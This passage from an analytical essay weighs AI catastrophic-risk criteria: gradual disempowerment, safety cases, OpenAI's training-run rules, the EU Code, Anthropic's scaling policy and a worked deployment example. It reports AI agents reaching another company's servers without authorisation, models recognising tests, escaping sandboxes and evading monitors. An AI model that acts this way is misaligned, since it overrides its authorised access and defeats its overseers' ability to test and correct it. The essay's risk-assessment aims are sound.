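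They also expect the change to be slow, because companies have to build products with a new method, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, and the gains took nearly 40 years to show in the productivity figures. Safety concerns slow adoption further. A tool that the company Epic sold to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict.

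Organisations also test a system on minor jobs before trusting it with major ones. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before letting it run a factory.

Deliberate misuse needs different defences, because a model often lacks the information to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A marketing department and a fraudster can ask for the same persuasive email. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want to rely mainly on defences where attacks arrive, such as email filters, secure browsers and checks on people who order dangerous biological materials. They call this approach *resilience*, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage when it does. They contrast it with *nonproliferation*, which tries to keep powerful models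 in few hands. They think nonproliferation would be very hard to enforce and would leave many products dependent on the same few models and their flaws.

A developer's capability threshold is therefore a poor guide to when society will feel the effects. *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay from the AI as Normal Technology newsletter, states flatly that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined point at which AI can do most of what people can.

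### Where the argument is weaker

Attackers can use AI without waiting for companies to redesign their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this in a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, where they explain that they meant slow adoption only as an argument about jobs and the economy. Their argument about misuse relies on defenders gaining at least as much from AI as attackers do. The claim that no threshold leads to sudden impacts is therefore much better supported for employment than for hacking.

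They wrote the later essay in reply to Derek Thompson, who had accepted their account of the economy but not their account of risk. Thompson noted that US growth was still average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had looked easy to automate. But he argued that AI develops dangerous abilities its makers don't foresee, and that this could justify the government keeping some products off the market.

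Narayanan and Kapoor answered that security workers have already been through a similar change. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have found software flaws on a superhuman scale, and they came to be used mainly for defense. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that such transitions cause harm, that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are badly defended, and that limiting access to the best models might help in the short run. But they estimated that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, are at most a few months behind the best closed ones.

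The Hugging Face incident did not require anyone to adopt a system. OpenAI's agents reached another company's production servers within days of beginning to cooperate, though no one had decided to trust them with access. A defender of the normal view could correctly reply that this happened during a test. OpenAI also tightened its controls afterward, much as we would expect from the paperclip example, but by then the failed test had already harmed an outsider.

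In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Adoption has gone much further inside AI companies. Anthropic reported in its stock market filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026 (The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*). A company that makes a coding tool will adopt it sooner than a hospital will, so this figure is weak evidence about the wider economy. It still matters for risk, because that code helps to build the next model.

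AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's claims, including that AI will diffuse slowly and that control is enough without alignment. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and warns that AI may be very different from earlier technologies. Even if AI takes decades to spread, as electricity did, it could differ in kind because it could look for flaws in the systems it is installed in.

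Narayanan and Kapoor make predictions whose failure could count against their view. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. An assessor should follow the evidence on persuasion closely, because a system that could talk staff into giving it access would turn ability into power without slowly earning trust. The essay leaves out military AI, where governments may move faster.

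### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, share the focus on society but reach a much darker conclusion. Their argument runs:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they can't run without human work and thought.
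3. If AI does the work instead, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Losses in one area spread to others, because money buys political influence and laws shape the economy.
6. People could end up permanently unable to command resources or affect what happens to them.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, so even a dictator has to keep enough of them cooperative. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues cite states that live on oil revenue as a warning, because these states depend less on their citizens and can often ignore them.

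Workers would have less bargaining power if their government relied less on their taxes. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxing workers' wages and spending. If half the workers went on strike and stopped paying, it would lose 40% of its revenue and would have to negotiate. If taxes on AI companies' profits later supplied 90% of the revenue, the same strike would cost it only 5%. The workers could still vote, but they would have lost a way to make the government respect their votes.

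This can happen without anyone planning it. A firm hands decisions to AI because its competitors have done so, and a country automates its army because its rivals might. Attempts to fix the problem in one area can also move it to another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they then depend on a state that no longer needs their work or taxes.

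The result needn't look like a disaster. In what Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*, people stay comfortable, perhaps richer than ever, but have less and less influence over events. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Either could be an existential catastrophe, even without mass deaths, if the disempowerment were permanent.

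### Damage that accumulates

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A *decisive* risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. An *accumulative* risk comes from many smaller disruptions that weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

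Her main example is set in 2040, when AI-made falsehoods have ruined public debate, criminals hack household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to deal with. People who no longer trust the news, for instance, are less likely to follow official advice during a cyberattack.

A reviewer who looks at each change separately can easily miss this kind of danger, because each one may look harmless. Suppose a region's hospitals have 20% spare capacity, so they could cope with an emergency that needed 10%. After three changes that each use up four percentage points, they have only 8% left, and the same emergency would overwhelm them.

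Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in a collapse, while in Kulveit and colleagues' account institutions may keep running smoothly for someone else's benefit, so an assessor has to look for different signs of each. Falling spare capacity and failing services would point to a coming collapse, but the second danger might arrive with rising output and excellent public services. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about inequality, surveillance and the erosion of democracy, concerns they say roughly match Kasirzadeh's accumulative category. They think these harms are very serious but unlikely to be existential.

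### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) doubts that society would slide towards catastrophe without resisting. He objects that both accounts include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the slide. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and oppose it. They may even react before the technology arrives, because the mere expectation of very powerful AI could set off political upheaval, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. He calls such an upheaval a *social singularity*.

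Jedlička is right that a smooth decline is unlikely, and his criticism fits Kasirzadeh's scenario well. It is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. But that example can support either side, because many governments did eventually restrict smoking. The timing of resistance matters a great deal, because a protest movement has more power while the economy still needs its members' work. Conflict could also be dangerous in itself, so Jedlička's point makes the future less predictable but not much safer.

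A more direct objection is that people's work may stay valuable. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automated tasks to become cheap and people to move to other tasks, including specifying and supervising what AI does. If so, the third step of the argument fails. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, whereas AI may compete with people at nearly all mental work, including the new jobs. Nobody can settle this yet. The economic news that Thompson cites favours Narayanan and Kapoor so far, but it doesn't contradict Kulveit and colleagues, who don't claim that the change has already happened.

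Norway weakens the comparison with oil states, because it has enormous oil revenue and is still a democracy. But it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil, and it still taxes its citizens heavily. A country that wanted to copy it would have to secure people's rights before it stopped needing their labour.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, leaders at major AI companies argued publicly about how much people should hand over to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that promising to cure cancer was a terrible sales pitch if it meant "you are going to lose all agency and control and voice". On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

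Dario Amodei of Anthropic responded on the 26th to an article about the debate. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and said society should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security. He also criticised unnamed chief executives who say AI should be "just a tool" but don't build their products any differently.

The Straits Times pointed out that he did not address his earlier remarks. In February, he had told The New York Times that when lives or safety depend on a decision, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In late 2024, he had predicted that AI systems would be leaders and order people around.

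These statements may be consistent. People can predict something without recommending it, and doctors who let software set a drug dose haven't given up their free will as long as they can overrule the software or stop using it. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that many sensible decisions of this kind could add up to a handover that nobody chose. Amodei's general assurance and Altman's and Wang's objections to a handover don't address that argument. In the remarks reported, none of the three said how many decisions, or which ones, people must keep making themselves. Their companies also compete to sell systems that act for their users.

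Amodei came closest to naming a limit when he discussed AI that builds its own successors. He said that "we may want limits" on it, and that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously. He didn't say where the limit should be.

### What an assessor could measure

Some of the defences are fairly easy to measure, because organisations already keep records of them.

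| What to measure | Possible figure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Software repair | Time from the discovery of a flaw until most hospitals, schools and utilities have fixed it | Small organisations may not keep track |
| Biological defences | Share of orders for synthetic DNA that suppliers screen; days until health services notice an outbreak | A rare attack may not resemble past outbreaks |
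| Defenders' lead | Months until an open model matches a closed one at a dangerous task | Testers may miss what an open model can do |
| Concentration | Share of an essential service that depends on one model | Different products may use the same model underneath |
| Delegation | Share of major decisions made mainly by AI; money AI spends without supervision | A person's signature may not mean much |

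An assessment should consider the repair time and the defenders' lead together. Suppose a new closed model can find a flaw that leaves 1,000 hospitals exposed, and each month 30% of those still exposed fix it. If open models catch up after three months, 343 hospitals are still exposed. If they take six months, 118 are. If hospitals instead fixed the flaw at a rate of 50% a month, only 125 would be exposed after three months. Faster repairs would protect about as many hospitals as doubling the defenders' lead, and they would also help against human hackers.

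Early detection has a similar effect on disease. If infections double every four days, an outbreak that health services notice 20 days late is 32 times as large.

Concentration among suppliers tends to make failures rarer but larger. Suppose each supplier has a 1% chance each year of a fault that disables all its customers. If all of a country's hospitals use one supplier, there is a 1% chance each year that they all fail together. If ten independent suppliers share the hospitals equally, there is nearly a 10% chance each year that at least a tenth of the hospitals fail, but almost no chance that all of them do. The second arrangement carries much less catastrophic risk, even though failures are more frequent.

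Resilience and control can conflict. Releasing open models reduces dependence on a few companies, but nobody can recall them once they are out. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that open releases might make a superintelligent system harder to control if one ever existed, so they recommend such measures cautiously. They expect better warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more expertise in government to help no matter who turns out to be right.

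Delegation is the hardest to measure. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, the share of popular culture it produces and its part in writing laws. They concede that it is hard to tell whether AI is helping people or displacing their influence. A manager who approves 200 software recommendations a day has, on paper, made every one of those decisions. A better test would be to slip in 50 plainly wrong recommendations and count how many the manager rejects. If the manager rejects only five, the software is making most of the decisions.

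### A warning without a stopping point

Tests of a single model could not detect any of this, because every system in an economy could pass its hacking, biology and behaviour tests while people lost their influence over the economy. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, notes that leading developers usually test for weapons, hacking and sudden loss of control. Gradual loss of control involves many systems and no single event, so much of the work of preventing it falls to the organisations that use AI, whose risk management is less mature. Grey and Segerie add that responsibility for such harm is spread so widely that the usual ways of holding people to account don't fit.

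That makes the criterion a poor guide for a developer deciding whether to stop. Suppose the share of US income that goes to workers, which has stayed near 60% for over a century, fell to 55%. Nobody could say how much of the fall was due to one company's models, or whether withholding the next one would make a difference. Nobody knows what level would be dangerous, either. Kulveit and colleagues list the tipping points among the questions that still need research, and Kasirzadeh leaves it to other work to set critical thresholds.

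Governments are better placed to act on these measures, but they face difficulties too. Narayanan and Kapoor blame slow, divided government for the neglect of resilience in the United States, and say restricting a few companies is tempting partly because it is simpler. Kulveit and colleagues propose compulsory human oversight of critical decisions and taxes on AI revenue, but regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps. The more a rule costs companies, the more reason they have to evade it, and a country that gives up the gains alone may fall behind countries that don't.

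A modest rule could be useful even before anyone has found the tipping points. A regulator could require hospitals, banks and power companies to show once a year that their staff can run essential services for a week without AI. An organisation that failed would find out while it could still hire and train people to restore that ability.

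## Combining the criteria into one decision

A developer deciding whether to use or release a model usually has several kinds of evidence, which can support different decisions. A model may be dangerously good at hacking, behave well in every staged test, and write down so little of its reasoning that nobody can tell why it behaved well. Averaging those results would hide the problem, so the developer needs an argument that connects all the evidence to a particular use of the model.

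### The safety case

Other dangerous industries call such an argument a *safety case*. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Each use needs its own case, because a model that is safe enough on a sealed network may not be safe enough on the internet.

A capability threshold usually lets a developer go ahead unless tests show a danger, whereas a safety case requires the developer to show first that the system is safe enough, so missing evidence counts against the developer. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk.

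The case starts with a top claim, such as "If our engineers use this model on the company network for six months, it will not attack anyone else's computers." Nobody could test a claim as vague as "the model is safe". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists three arguments that developers typically use to support the top claim.

| Argument | What the developer has to show | Typical evidence | What would defeat it |
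|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model can't do the damage, even if someone tries | Repeated failures in well-elicited tests | One success, or a better way of using the model |
| Control | Safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model has the ability | Attacks on the sandbox; the monitor's detection rate | An escape, or a flaw that several safeguards share |
| Alignment | The model is unlikely to attempt the harm | Staged scenarios, training records, records of use | Signs that the model recognised the tests |

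As models become more capable, developers have to rely on arguments further down the table. When GPT-4o completed fewer than two of the 32 steps in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack, a developer could argue that models of its kind were unable to carry out such an attack alone. Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32, so its developer could no longer make that argument and had to rely on control. If such a model could also get out of its sandbox, much of the safety case would depend on whether it would try. In a 2024 paper on safety cases, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described a similar progression and added a further argument for much more powerful systems, based on deferring to AI advisers that have proved credible.

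When a developer can no longer argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, it has to argue that the model will behave safely, and the evidence for that tends to be weaker. Testers can repeat a hacking test a thousand times and count the successes, but a model may recognise a test of its conduct and change its behaviour. The developer has therefore lost its best evidence, and shouldn't expect a few reassuring behavioural tests to replace it.

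Apollo Research's current work inside OpenAI is a practical example of part of an alignment argument. According to the plan thezvi quotes, Apollo will assess four claims: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it during internal use, and people could detect the reasoning behind it. The third claim depends on the fourth, because a clean record of internal use would mean very little if nobody could have detected an attempt.

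### OpenAI's rules for training runs

Developers used to focus on the decision to release a model. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these documents would amount to safety cases, a goal OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of ability brings unplanned complexity. Requiring the documents during training makes sense, because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that nobody had yet decided to release.

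According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the process works like this:

1. The training team writes a case that covers alignment training, containment and monitoring.
2. Another member of the team writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the case and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer it.
3. The head of safety, the chief scientist and a head or vice-president of research review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
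4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.
5. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, OpenAI activates a plan to pause every affected run.

The dissent is the best part, because it gives someone the job of arguing against a project that their colleagues want to finish. The vetoes add less protection than the same number of independent vetoes would, because the reviewers work for the same company, read the same documents and face the same deadline, so they are likely to miss the same things. If three reviewers each had an even chance of spotting a bad case and judged independently, at least one would spot it 87.5% of the time. Shared mistakes would lower that figure. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi would extend the veto to the board and to technical staff.

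Some of the rules protect the evidence behind the decision. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that automatic graders should not have access to a model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade monitoring. Under the guidelines, developers should also track how often a model recognises tests and set a rate at which further progress is blocked. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

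thezvi thinks the list is good but wouldn't add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, even if OpenAI carried out all of it. He wants an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. He is right, because a blocked attempt supports the control argument but damages the alignment argument. A company that recorded only the successful block would be keeping half the result.

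### How the EU Code decides what is acceptable

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, combines the criteria more explicitly than most company policies. Signing it is voluntary, but according to Stelling and colleagues, a company can use it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, and signatories must give their safety frameworks to the EU AI Office.

The Code's safety and security chapter covers models that pose systemic risk and divides the sources of that risk into three groups. The first is capabilities, such as hacking and evading human oversight. The second is propensities, such as deceiving people and colluding with other AI systems. The third is affordances and other features of the setting, such as access to tools, the number of users, how the company releases the model and how easy its guardrails are to remove. Every signatory has to assess four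 risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

For each of the four, the company then decides whether the risk is acceptable:

1. It defines measurable tiers of risk. These must refer to capabilities, and may also refer to propensities, risk estimates or other measures. The model must still be below at least one tier.
2. It explains how it will use the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk, and why that keeps them acceptable.
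3. It leaves a safety margin for errors in the tests and weaknesses in the safeguards.
4. It goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it adds safeguards and assesses the model again, or it restricts, withholds or withdraws the model.

Under the Code, a company must therefore study behaviour and access, but only ability has to appear in the tiers. This works well for biological weapons but less well for a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back because of its behaviour. A company that wanted the Code to catch such a model would have to write a behavioural tier voluntarily.

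The requirement to judge the overall risk is valuable, because four risks that are each just tolerable may not be tolerable together. The Code's main weakness is that the company sets its own tiers and decides what "acceptable" means. The AI Office can challenge the result, but it has to argue against a standard the company chose.

### Anthropic drops the promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, also moved from fixed rules towards a broader argument. In earlier versions, which followed the if-then form, Anthropic promised to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. The new version still links capability thresholds to safeguards, but it separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. The most demanding safeguards are largely in the second group.

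The policy adds regular Risk Reports, which Anthropic planned to publish every three to six months. Each report covers what the models can do, how that could lead to harm and which safeguards are in place, then gives an overall assessment of the risk. It resembles a safety case for the whole company. A Risk Report can explain why a moderately capable model with poor safeguards is riskier than a more capable one with good safeguards, whereas a threshold could give only a yes or no about one ability.

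Anthropic said it made the change because tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and no single company could achieve some of the strongest safeguards, such as security against the best-resourced states. It also argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic would now delay development only if it had a significant lead over competitors and judged the risk of catastrophe significant.

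The first reason is sound, as the arguments over biology and AI research have shown. But uncertainty about a threshold is equally a reason to apply the safeguards early, as Anthropic did in 2025. The argument about competitors is more plausible, but every company can make it at the same time, in which case none of them stops.

Chris Painter of METR welcomed some of the changes but worried that without firm thresholds the danger could increase gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. His worry is justified, because a company that publishes a new overall judgement twice a year can describe each increase in risk as small, and METR has already found fault with the first report.

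Risk Reports have still been useful. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says they often reveal things that are embarrassing or alarming for the companies that write them. But he doubts that a law could specify a report that a reluctant company would find hard to game. He points out that Anthropic already has a compliance framework for California's SB 53 separate from its own policy, so a regulator might receive one document while the company works from another.

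### The delay of November 2026

Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic slowed down. Amodei (2026) had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. On 30 November he announced what Anthropic would do. Its main step, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, was to postpone pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect its model weights better and improve alignment. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, and has found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

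Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* quotes him as saying "we will extend the delay if we are not satisfied" with progress by January. Smaller research projects are continuing. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models that had not met its standards, and limited internal use of another while testing continued.

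The second measure is a waiting period. For 14 days after training a new model, Anthropic will not use it to research the capabilities of the next one, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Amodei proposes a much longer period, 60 to 90 days, for the law. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research ran for 78 days. A review of that length could fit into the proposed legal period but not into two weeks, which is enough for standard tests and perhaps a short investigation.

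Diario TI reports that Amodei presents these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, though in the essay he says he hopes to formalise them over time. He still thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build it first and he believes companies can build it safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how he would find out he was wrong.

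The six-week delay gives competitors significant time to catch up. Mathur quotes Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and that American models are six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is therefore about an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. But the delay also fits the weaker promise of February, since Anthropic slowed down while it was ahead of most of its rivals. We don't yet know what it would do if it were in second place. Anthropic also hasn't given a measurable standard that outsiders could use in January to judge whether it should extend the delay.

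### One model, three uses

To see how the criteria fit together, suppose a company has trained a model that is very good at hacking, and its executives are considering three options. They could have thirty security staff run it on a sealed network to find flaws in widely used software, let forty vetted organisations use a hosted version with internet access, or publish the weights.

| Criterion | Result | What it suggests by itself |
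|---|---|---|
| General ability | Training took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the EU line | Examine the model closely |
| Hacking ability | Completes a full simulated attack in 6 runs out of 10 | Add strong safeguards or stop |
| Estimated risk | $78 million a year in added damage from the hosted version, against a limit of $50 million | Restrict the release |
| Behaviour | No unauthorised attack in 1,000 staged runs | Go ahead |
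| Oversight | The monitor catches 60% of planted harmful actions | Wait |
| Society | Hospitals would take months to repair the flaws it finds | Help defenders quickly; keep it from attackers |

Counting how many criteria a model passes would be a mistake, because the criteria measure different things. Good behaviour in tests is evidence about whether the model will attack on its own, but it is almost no evidence about what an extortion gang could do with a stolen copy.

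A better rule follows from the chain between ability and harm. Harm by any one route needs every link, so one dependable barrier can block that route, but one open route is enough for a catastrophe. The company should therefore list the routes for each use and go ahead only if every route has at least one strong enough barrier. Several weaker barriers might do instead, if they fail independently. A good result can make up for a bad one only on the same route.

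Some of the minimum standards should come in pairs. In the method Stelling and colleagues describe, if an indicator of risk reaches a set level, an indicator of control must reach a matching level, and the company justifies the pair by estimating the risk that remains. Suppose this company had written beforehand that any model able to complete the simulated attack can have internet access only with a monitor that catches 95% of harmful actions. The company needs to write this down first, as in the standard risk management process Ziosi and colleagues describe, where an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk while planning, before it analyses anything.

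#### Internal use

The first route is an attack by the model itself. A thousand test runs without an attempted attack would normally put the rate of attempts below 0.3% with 95% confidence. But the model appeared to recognise the test in 400 of those runs, so only 600 are good evidence, and the limit rises to 0.5%. If the security staff give the model 2,000 tasks a week, it could attempt up to 10 attacks a week, and the monitor would miss four of those 10.

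The sealed network has to stop those attempts. If it has no cable or radio link to anything else, the weak monitor matters much less, because an attack cannot reach other systems. If only software separates the network, the company must test the separation by having the model itself try to escape. If all 500 attempts fail, the model's success rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.6% per attempt. At 10 attempts a week, that would mean about three escapes a year. This is an upper bound rather than a forecast, but it is a good reason to disconnect the network physically.

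The other routes to harm are misuse by staff and theft of the weights. The company can limit misuse by naming the 30 users and recording what they do, and limit theft by storing the weights on the same isolated machines. If those barriers hold, the answer is yes.

That would not permit all internal use. If every employee could use the model with internet access, and they gave it 20,000 tasks a week, there could be up to 100 attempts, of which the monitor would miss 40. The company might be tempted to treat this as a minor extension, and outsiders may never hear of it. OpenAI's framework for meeting its legal duties, for example, applies mainly to models it has deployed externally. It covers internal use only in some cases, for the risk that a model gets around oversight.

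#### Limited release

Once outside organisations can use the model, the main danger is a stolen account. Suppose each of the 40 has a 2% chance a year of losing control of its account, and that a thief does $30 million of damage if the monitor catches the misuse and $200 million if it doesn't. The expected damage is

40 × 0.02 × (0.6 × $30 million + 0.4 × $200 million) = $78 million a year

With a monitor that catches 95%, the figure falls to $31 million, which is within the limit. The company could also get under the limit by keeping its current monitor and admitting only 20 organisations, which would halve the damage to $39 million.

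The company should resist that solution. The 2% is a guess, and if the true figure were 6%, the expected damage would be about $118 million even with 20 customers. The measured 60% fails the standard the company set in advance. An uncertain risk estimate should be enough to justify adding a restriction, but not removing one. So the company should hold off until the monitor improves or it offers a version without the dangerous hacking skill.

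While the company waits, the 40 organisations can't use the model to protect themselves. The company can still give them much of the benefit by having its own staff use the model on the sealed network to find software flaws, then report them privately to the software's makers.

#### Published weights

If the weights were published, people could run the model without the sandbox, the monitor or the accounts. Anyone could also retrain it, so its good behaviour would offer little reassurance. Publication could be justified only if the model couldn't do serious damage or if society could absorb whatever attackers did with it. The hacking test showed that the model can do serious damage, and hospitals make repairs too slowly for society to absorb the attacks.

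The company should not publish the model. Publishing would add little risk if an equally capable model were already available, but a prediction that someone else will soon publish one is not enough, because publication is the only one of the three decisions that nobody can reverse. The company should reconsider only when hospitals have made the repairs or an equivalent model is in circulation.

### Who gives the verdict

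The company could favour itself at every step of this reasoning. It chose the routes, the 95% standard and the figures in the estimate. A company that wanted to release the model could have called the 60% "promising" and stressed the thousand clean runs.

Few companies have strong internal checks against this. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of 12 safety frameworks scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like a pause, and they often didn't make clear who had the final say.

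Even people who mean well can have conflicting motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks whether the industry should police itself at all. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, while preparing to go public and advertising a possible market of $30 trillion. Amodei partly agrees. He says self-regulation isn't enough because one noncompliant company could endanger the public, and he wants government agencies or licensed testers to be able to block training and internal use as well as releases.

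Outside experts without that power are still useful. The four organisations now working inside OpenAI can find errors in its safety cases, but Apollo, for one, cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. A fine may not change much either. Stelling and colleagues report that under California's law a company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of at most $1 million per violation, and that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

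Outsiders should have more authority over decisions that are harder to undo. A company could reasonably decide by itself to run the invented model on a sealed network, if it sent its safety case to a regulator. For the limited release, it should need the agreement of an independent evaluator chosen by the regulator. The regulator should decide whether the company can publish the weights, because they couldn't be recalled if someone discovered a problem later.
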